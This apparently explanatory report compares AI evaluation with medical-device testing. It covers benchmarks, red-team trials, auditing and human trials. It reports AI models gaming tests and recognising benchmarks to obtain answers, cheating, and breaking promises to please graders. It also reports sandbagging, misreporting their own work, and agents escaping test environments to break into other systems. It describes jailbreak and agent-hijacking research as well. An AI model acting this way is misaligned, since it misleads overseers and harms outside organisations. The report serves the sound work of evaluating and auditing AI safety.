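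In each of the 500 tasks, the model receives a report of a fault in one of 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, along with the project's code from before a programmer fixed the fault. The model must then write its own fix, and a program runs two sets of tests on it. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The second already passes and should keep passing, which suggests that the fix has not broken anything else. The model never sees the tests and gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

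Anyone who runs the benchmark still has to decide how to set it up. *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tests many models, does this. The prompt contains the fault report, a list of tools and an instruction not to alter the project's tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function during a sound repair and fail because the tests use the old name. The model can run commands and edit files until it finishes or uses up a large allowance of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Epoch AI cuts off internet access and deletes the project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human programmer's fix. It also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers.

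These choices have rough counterparts in the cell test:

| Choice in the benchmark | Counterpart in the cell test |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Device sample and type of cell |
| Prompt, tools and token allowance | Extraction liquid, temperature and time |
| Number of attempts | Number of replicate wells |
| Scoring rule | Dye reading and 30% threshold |
| Old code, which must fail the tests, and the human fix, which must pass | Positive and negative controls |

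The analogy is weakest in how repeated attempts are scored. A laboratory averages the results from its wells to reduce random error. An AI tester may also average several attempts, but can instead count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, its average score on that task is 20%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 89%. The 20% figure suits a customer who wants a repair to work straight away, while the 89% figure is more relevant to a hacking test, because an attacker can usually try again.

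### Elicitation as extraction

In an extract test, a toxic chemical does not damage the cells if it stays in the device. Similarly, a model's ability does not affect its score if the prompts and tools fail to bring it out. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its tools, test environments and token limits and reran key models, and the same models scored significantly higher. A set-up as weak as the earlier one could give a false pass in a test for a dangerous capability.

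No single test set-up is best for every model, much as serum seems to draw some chemicals out of a plastic and mask others. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Prompts that worked well on one model sometimes did little better than chance on another. An evaluator who tunes prompts on last year's model and reuses them on this year's may therefore conclude that the new model lacks an ability when the prompts just don't suit it.

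ISO's aim of simulating or exaggerating clinical use suggests that evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities should give the model at least as much help as a determined user could. Exaggeration has limits in both fields. Too much heat can change a device's plastic, and training a model further on the test tasks produces a different model from the one the developer will release. But if anyone can download the model, users can do that training themselves, so evaluators should treat it as foreseeable misuse.

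### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

Better elicitation does not help if the tasks measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning with school word problems, and a program checks the answers for an exact match. A high score is good evidence of reasoning only if a model cannot get one some other way, such as by recalling the answers.

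For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness" in AI alignment benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% included at least some tasks chosen because the data were easy to obtain.

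Convenient data can mislead in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's good score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% offered evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The review includes no papers after 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better.

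SWE-bench is named for software engineering, but Brand and Denain, who examined it for Epoch AI, consider it limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. Passing the tests also does not mean a project would want the fix. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

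In METR's study, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they also turned down about a third of the human fixes that their projects had accepted. Some of the rejected AI fixes were only badly written, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

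### Faulty tests and leaked answers

To make SWE-bench Verified reliable, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Eighteen months later, it stopped using the benchmark, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Most of the faults were in tests that reject correct work. In one case, the tests require a function name that the task description never mentions, so a model can fix the problem and still fail. In another, the description covers one problem but the tests check for fixes to three.

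Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark. Faulty tests are probably less common among the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI looked where they were most likely to turn up. METR saw far fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 tasks and found a valid fix for only one of them. Both results can be right, because a test that would reject some good fixes doesn't wrongly fail a model that submits a bad one.

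OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. It gave GPT-5 each task and its solution, and had it question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human programmer's fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 could give hints, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

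This experiment shows exposure, but not how many points the exposure added to scores. More direct evidence came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included information from the project's later release notes.

Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, but we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A model benefits more from leaks when it has seen more of the leaked material, so a rising score may partly reflect greater exposure. OpenAI now recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and less serious leaks.

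In a test for a dangerous capability, a scoring program that rejects working attacks could produce a false pass. A leaked answer could produce a false alarm, because the model might repeat the published solution without being able to find a new one.

### Voting answers and the test article

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored very differently on two election tests in 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found that it gave accurate and complete answers to 64% of English questions about how to vote. On Anthropic's own election test, it responded appropriately 99.8% of the time.

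The scores are compatible because the tests measure different things. Anthropic tested whether the model declined 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and helped with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. A model could do this perfectly and still give a voter the wrong registration deadline. Someone who read only that Claude had scored nearly 100% on an election test could easily assume that it would get such facts right.

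A second difficulty is that the test article may differ from the product voters use. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through developer interfaces, which let a program send prompts straight to a model. They switched on web search and set the location to the relevant state to better match what a voter would see, but they warn that these interfaces may lack the consumer product's hidden instructions, content filters and election safeguards. They also ran each prompt only once, in ten states chosen partly for their recent changes and controversies.

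Developers have disputed poor results on these grounds. In 2024, experts rated AI models' answers to voting questions for the news outlet Proof News. Meta and Google objected that the testers had used developer interfaces, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes a Meta spokesman who said that the tested model, Llama 2, was meant for developers. He said that when Meta put the same prompts to its consumer chatbot, most responses directed users to authoritative sources.

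The objection is sound in principle, for the same reason that the FDA prefers to test a device in its final finished form. But Meta ran that comparison itself. The testers could better settle such a dispute by sending the same prompts through both routes on the same days and publishing both sets of answers.

The developer version is also a real product, since other companies build chatbots on it. A poor result there is useful to those companies and their customers, as long as the report identifies the version tested.

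### A plastic cannot recognise the test

An AI model may behave differently if something in the prompt indicates a test, whereas plastic tubing releases the same chemicals under the same conditions whether or not anybody is measuring. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an extreme case. In some runs of BrowseComp, which measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and obtained its answers.

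Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and its measured frequency depends heavily on the method. The simplest method is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such remarks were extremely rare in its experiments, but treats the count as a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

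Asking the model directly gives much higher figures. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that frontier models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. This ability is also hard to measure fairly. Li and colleagues found that which model produced the real-use transcripts affected the results enough to change the ranking of the models under test.

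Anthropic's investigators instead use tools that read a model's internal activity, and another model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The company reported that it had in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the forum post that gives these figures, criticises the company for saying little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the change, a reader cannot correct the audit's results for it.

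Chinese models, like American ones, can recognize safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### How recognition changes the result

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and some experiments support this concern. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, altered how much models reasoned about being tested. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and decreased when they introduced it.

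*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Adding one line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task, and the author calls the work very tentative.

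In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied long tasks in which a model encounters a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, so a developer who relied on those tests would have had too many false alarms.

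Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation may be what a model believes the test is for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct aim raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong aim lowered that rate. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

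This may also help explain the Fable result, because the added line announced a test and also described it as measuring behaviour, which is close to stating the aim. However, the models and tasks differed, so the two findings may have separate causes. Either way, a tester cannot assume that recognition always makes the score too good, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

### Training that teaches models to please a grader

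A related problem can arise before anyone runs a benchmark. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what the developer intends, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

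Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed those preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

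The researchers compared an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended far more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between them. These versions had received capabilities training but no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

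Højmark and colleagues used extra training because simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt might have looked like a test. In some of their transcripts, models did treat a stated preference as a trap and chose the answer an evaluator would presumably want.

A model that aims to please graders may pass a benchmark for good behaviour as reliably as a well-behaved model. If both are equally likely to pass, the multiplier from the arithmetic of screening is 1, so a pass does not change the odds that the model is well behaved rather than aiming to please graders. Adding more prompts of the same kind does not change those odds either.

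### What benchmarks still do well

Benchmarks remain useful for questions that do not depend on predicting behaviour in the world. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient for medical chatbots. A developer can collect patients' questions and check whether the benchmark's resemble them, but only studies of people can show what patients do with the answers.

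The most obvious advantage of benchmarks is that they are cheap to repeat. Once a benchmark exists, a developer can run it overnight, change the system and run it again. Large benchmarks can be expensive, though. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that running HELM, a large benchmark suite, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours.

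Benchmarks also let people compare models on the same tasks. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a normal use of the results. A faulty test that rejects every model's answer lowers all the scores but does not change their order. The comparison works only if the set-up stays the same, so Epoch AI reran key models after its upgrade and leaves the older results off its default graph.

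Even with an unchanged set-up, a comparison between models can mislead if the newer model has seen more of the answers or recognises the test more often. In peralice's task, the size of the apparent improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 depended on whether the prompt included a line identifying the benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1 without the line and 46 points less often with it.

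A benchmark is most like the cell test when it is used to reject a system early. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in reply to plain requests, the developer can fix it before paying skilled people to attack it. The failure is informative even if the benchmark is narrow, because the developer can read the harmful answer.

Somebody should investigate a failed benchmark, like a cytotoxic result, before rejecting the product, since the cause may be a faulty scoring rule or a model that misread the purpose of the test. The investigation can also confirm the failure. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong because Fable 5.2's account of its work looked honest. A closer reading showed that the numbers in that account did not match those in the model's code.

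## Red-team trials as the second stage

A system that passes its benchmarks can go on to a red-team trial, which roughly corresponds to animal testing for a medical device. But red-team trials have no equivalent of ISO 10993, and Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, report that the field has not agreed on the scope, structure or criteria of these trials.

### How a trial works

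OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one trial in detail. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

A trial starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, what they would want from the system and what resources they would have. Without one, a team can spend its time on trivial failures, such as getting a chatbot to swear. In this case the imagined attacker wanted the kinds of biological help that OpenAI's policies forbid.

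The next choice is who does the testing. The institute's team included specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems, because someone has to judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would help an attacker. Majumdar and colleagues note that most company employees who do this work know little about law, history or linguistics, and that most testing is only in English. Long exposure to harmful material can also distress the testers.

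The developer then decides how much access to give. OpenAI let the institute use prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, but the extra access exposes weaknesses sooner by exaggerating real use, as harsh extraction conditions do in a cell test. Testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from test environments in 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems.

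The time given to red-team trials varies widely. The institute took about six hours to defeat the safeguards of a later model, GPT-5.5, according to the news outlet Digital Today. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that an automated search for attacks on that model used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. A model that survives six hours of attack has passed a much easier test than one that survives six months, so a reader needs to know how much time the testers had.

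The testers also need to agree on what counts as success. In the 2025 trial, they were looking for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent across a range of harmful requests. The attack on GPT-5.5 met a strict version of this standard. It produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking query that OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

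Finally, the testers report the problems they found, the developer fixes them, and the testers attack again. In the 2025 trial, the two sides met roughly once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of these led OpenAI to repair software, change how it enforced its policies, or retrain the programs that flag dangerous content. Majumdar and colleagues add that the developer should check that each fix has not caused a new problem. They consider red teaming performative if nobody tracks the findings and acts on them.

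OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra before release by replaying jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds of automated attacks. Replaying an old attack can confirm that a known hole is closed, but a slight variation may still get through. The security company Penligent notes that the UK institute found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it knew about, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

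### What a trial adds to a benchmark, and what it lacks

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from using either. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack could let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. It worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

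A benchmark that tested each flaw separately would probably have recorded both as harmless. CAISI's testers found the danger because they kept working on an unpromising result and could bring in a technique from another field.

Testers can also spread an attack over several turns, starting with an innocent question and changing their approach when the model refuses. They can attack the whole product too. The UK institute found settings in OpenAI's products that let malicious content in or out without alerting the moderation system, which nobody could find by testing the model alone. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teaming still concentrates on the model.

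Red-team trials don't include ordinary users. CAISI's 50% measures how reliably one attack worked when experts used it, so it can't be used to estimate how many users would have encountered that attack. To estimate frequencies, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model replace the last reply, and grades the replacements automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. But a sample of ordinary conversations may contain no expert attackers, so a developer needs both kinds of evidence.

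The special access also makes some findings hard to apply to real use. By the end of the 2025 trial, the institute's testers were setting off many moderation flags before they found a universal attack. With the ban system on, an attacker doing the same would probably have lost the account before finding one.

### How far the comparison with animal tests goes

Animal tests and red-team trials may both reveal harms that nobody had listed in advance, because they add a complex living participant that earlier tests lack. A guinea pig's immune system can react to a coating, and a human tester can respond to a refusal by trying a new idea. But neither kind of test reproduces ordinary use. A plate on a sheep's leg does not carry a patient's weight or last through a patient's working life, and people paid to break a chatbot do not use it for everyday tasks such as planning dinner.

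The comparison with animal tests is weak in that red-team trials usually have nobody standing in for the victim. The animal stands in for the patient and suffers any harm the device does, whereas a red-team tester stands in for an attacker. For instance, a trial can establish that a chatbot will encourage a user's delusions, but because the tester isn't deluded, the trial can't show how those replies would affect someone who is.

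Human testers, unlike animals, also try to make the product fail and get better at it, so two teams may differ far more than two groups of guinea pigs would. Some red-team trials use no human testers. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to discover new attacks by itself, and used it against the GPT-5.6 models. That kind of trial is closer to a mechanical test that bends a stent until it breaks than to an animal test.

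### Why an attack success rate is not a safety score

Red-team results are often published as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeeded. The rate depends not only on the model but also on the testers' skill, the requests they chose, how often they tried and who judged the answers, so a low rate may reflect either a robust model or weak attacks.

A high rate can be uninformative too. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. If its experts always succeed eventually, their success doesn't show which system is safer. The effort they needed is more informative, since it differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. If experts needed 15 minutes to break one model and 10 hours to break another (the times are invented), a one-hour trial would distinguish the two, but a week-long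 trial would not, because both would fail.

Kaur, whose bound for clean benchmark results appeared earlier, extends the same reasoning to red teaming. The calculation needs two rates. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure draws out harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. These play the roles of sensitivity and of one minus specificity. Each failed attempt then provides this much evidence that the model is acceptable:

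Discrimination (in bits) = log₂[(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)]

One bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, their ratio is 9, so one failed attempt divides the odds by nine and provides 3.17 bits. A benchmark aimed at a harm rate of one in 1,000 would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

Now keep q₁ at 0.9 and raise q₀ to 0.85. The ratio falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.10, or 1.5, which is only 0.58 bits. Even five failed attempts add up to just 2.92 bits, less than one attempt with the first procedure. For someone who starts at even odds, the results are:

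| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Failed attempts | Remaining chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 50% |

Anyone who measured these procedures only on unsafe models would report the same 90% success rate for all of them. The difference also matters when an attack succeeds. A success raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 90% with the first procedure but only to 51% with the second, although the developer should still fix whatever the testers found. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them on real procedures.

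An "attempt" here means a whole campaign, so a tester who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second independent trial requires someone else to start over without knowing what the first tester learned. Kaur thinks people are most likely to misuse the formula by counting each message separately, because this could make one afternoon's work look like overwhelming evidence of safety.

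### When two success rates can be compared

People also use attack success rates to rank models or attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. They explain the first condition with an example from clinical trials, where nobody would declare a treatment better because more patients survived two years with it than survived three years without it.

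Red-team studies do make comparisons of that kind. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which researchers reported that their jailbreak succeeded for 89% of harmful requests and a rival method for 31%. The rival method generated one response per request, while theirs generated 392 and used a scoring program to pick the most promising. If each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

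Repetition alone may explain much of the success of more elaborate attacks. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, but gave the undisguised requests only one try. On Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, the undisguised requests succeeded 31% of the time, while the best jailbreak method scored 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each undisguised request 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, 83% succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% isn't exact.

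The second condition fails if the requests are not harmful. The 160 requests in that study included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine would look unsafe even though it had behaved reasonably.

A red-team trial can also fail because of the judge, which is often another AI model. Suppose two systems each give harmful answers to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it recognises 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the reported attack success rate is 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The judge's errors account for the entire 14-point gap. In practice,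 two automatic judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm, an error they rarely made with other models.

A fair comparison of two systems would therefore use the same requests and the same number of tries, and check the judge's accuracy on each system separately. These steps are unnecessary when the aim is only to find faults. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a trial can serve as an existence proof, and the fault that CAISI's attack exposed in ChatGPT Agent would have been worth fixing even if nobody had measured the attack's success rate.

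### Models as positive and negative controls

Like a cell test, a red-team trial could have a positive control, a model with a known fault, and a negative control, a model known to be sound. Testers could use these controls to estimate q₁ and q₀. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models with known faults but almost never publish how often their testers catch them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 positive controls. Each was a copy of the same model, trained to have one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattering every user or inventing citations about AI safety, and then trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its fault. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue,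 one was right in 58.0%.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a model whose fault arose by accident.

Positive controls need checking as well, because failing to find a fault that is barely present does not show that a tester did badly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a standard in advance for 13 AuditBench models. Each had to show its fault in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven of the 13 met the standard. Sheshadri and colleagues' main results come from models based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, so those results may not share the problem.

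Every AuditBench target has a planted fault, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both positive and negative controls. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. A second team had to identify which models sandbagged without knowing how the first team had trained them.

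After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had flagged one of the two sandbaggers, but it had also flagged all three sound models and cleared the other sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two of the five correctly. The most useful technique was training a model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. But this sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

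The first team made the exercise deliberately hard by giving models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are far too few to estimate either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. Even so, without the sound models, the results would have shown that the team looking for sandbaggers caught one of two, but not that it was flagging nearly everything.

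Negative controls are harder to obtain than positive ones. ISO's committee could use polyethylene certified as harmless to cells, but nobody can certify a large AI model as free of faults. Taylor and colleagues' sound models were sound only in that they did not sandbag, which is enough for a trial about sandbagging, but a trial about another harm would need its own controls. Kaur suggests that testers who cannot measure q₀ use its highest plausible value. With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ assumed to be at most 0.5, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by at least five.

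That figure still depends on the control behaving like the model under test. If the model under test recognises the trial and hides its fault but the control does not, q₁ will be too high, and a campaign that finds no fault will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

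## Human trials and limited deployment as the later stages

Benchmarks and red-team trials both leave out the ordinary user. To learn what happens when a patient, a nurse or a programmer relies on an AI system, a developer has to let some of them try it, and somebody then bears the risk if it goes wrong. The common ways of doing this are listed here in rough order of how much harm a bad system could do:

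| Form | What happens to the system's output | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with volunteers | Volunteers use it on invented cases or agreed tasks | The volunteers |
| Shadow mode | A computer logs it, and nobody acts on it | People whose data the system processes |
| Supervised pilot | Professionals see it and decide whether to act | Their patients or clients |
| Restricted release | Selected customers use it as they like | The customers and outsiders |

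Developers can combine these forms or skip some. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, suggests shadow trials, clinical pilots or staged rollouts before a health product is broadly released.

### Members of the public with invented illnesses

In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants use the AI, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. Raman and colleagues base much of their argument about medical benchmarks on a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, the trial used ten medical scenarios and had 1,298 participants, all members of the public. They were asked to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such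 as staying at home or going to hospital. Some had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024), and a control group did not.

| Task | Model alone, given the full case | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 95% | 34% |
| Choosing the right course of action | 56% | 44% |

People given a model chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming conditions. A hospital that had seen only the 95% figure would have expected much better results.

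Nobody in the trial was ill, so bad advice could not hurt anyone. That also limits the result, because a person with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it less well.

Raman and colleagues tried to explain the drop of 61 percentage points. When they replaced the doctors' complete case descriptions with questions written by patients, the models' accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. It then fell to 64% when the questions came up over several turns of conversation. They attribute the remaining 30 points to the step between the model's answer and the user's decision. For example, a chatbot may mention the right illness without the user settling on it.

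The split between the first two losses depends on the order of the changes. The 30 points are a remainder, so they include anything else that differed between the models' tests and the trial. Still, a benchmark that used patients' own words and longer conversations could have revealed about half of the gap.

### Testing each assumption separately

Raman and colleagues propose a procedure based on this split. They distinguish task assumptions, which concern the conversations (for example, that patients will supply all the relevant facts), from outcome assumptions, which concern what happens afterwards (for example, that patients will follow the advice).

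The designers of a benchmark would fill in a form called a BenchmarkCard. They would record who wrote the questions, whether the questions contain all the necessary information, whether the model gets more than one turn, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. For the benchmark in the medical trial, they would record that experienced physicians wrote complete cases and that the model had one turn to answer. A clinic planning a chatbot for patients could then see that none of these conditions holds for its own use.

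The clinic would next go through five steps:

1. Compare the card with the planned use and list the differences.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as questions from real patients.
3. Measure how far performance drops on those data, and improve the model where the drop is large.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance and by how much evidence already exists.
5. Run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the most important ones that lack evidence.

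If an assumption fails, the clinic can sometimes make it true by changing the product. For example, if patients forget the chatbot's advice, reminders might help.

Like the biological evaluation of a device, the procedure can miss an assumption nobody has thought of. Cost is another objection. Raman and colleagues reply that a few samples are enough to test the task assumptions, and they want a public database of trials so that one clinic can use another's results. These measures help less with the fifth step, because a randomised trial is expensive and its results may not apply to a different group of patients. Raman and colleagues have not tested whether BenchmarkCards improve decisions, and their 31-to-30 split comes from a single trial.

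### Novices in a biology laboratory

The medical trial tested whether a promising score would lead to a benefit. Researchers can use the same design when a high score suggests a risk. Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which raises the fear that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

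Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the estimate of the effect is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval extends from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The intermediate results suggest that the models helped a little. For growing cells, the success rate was 69% with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

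The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes in the genetic design work. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

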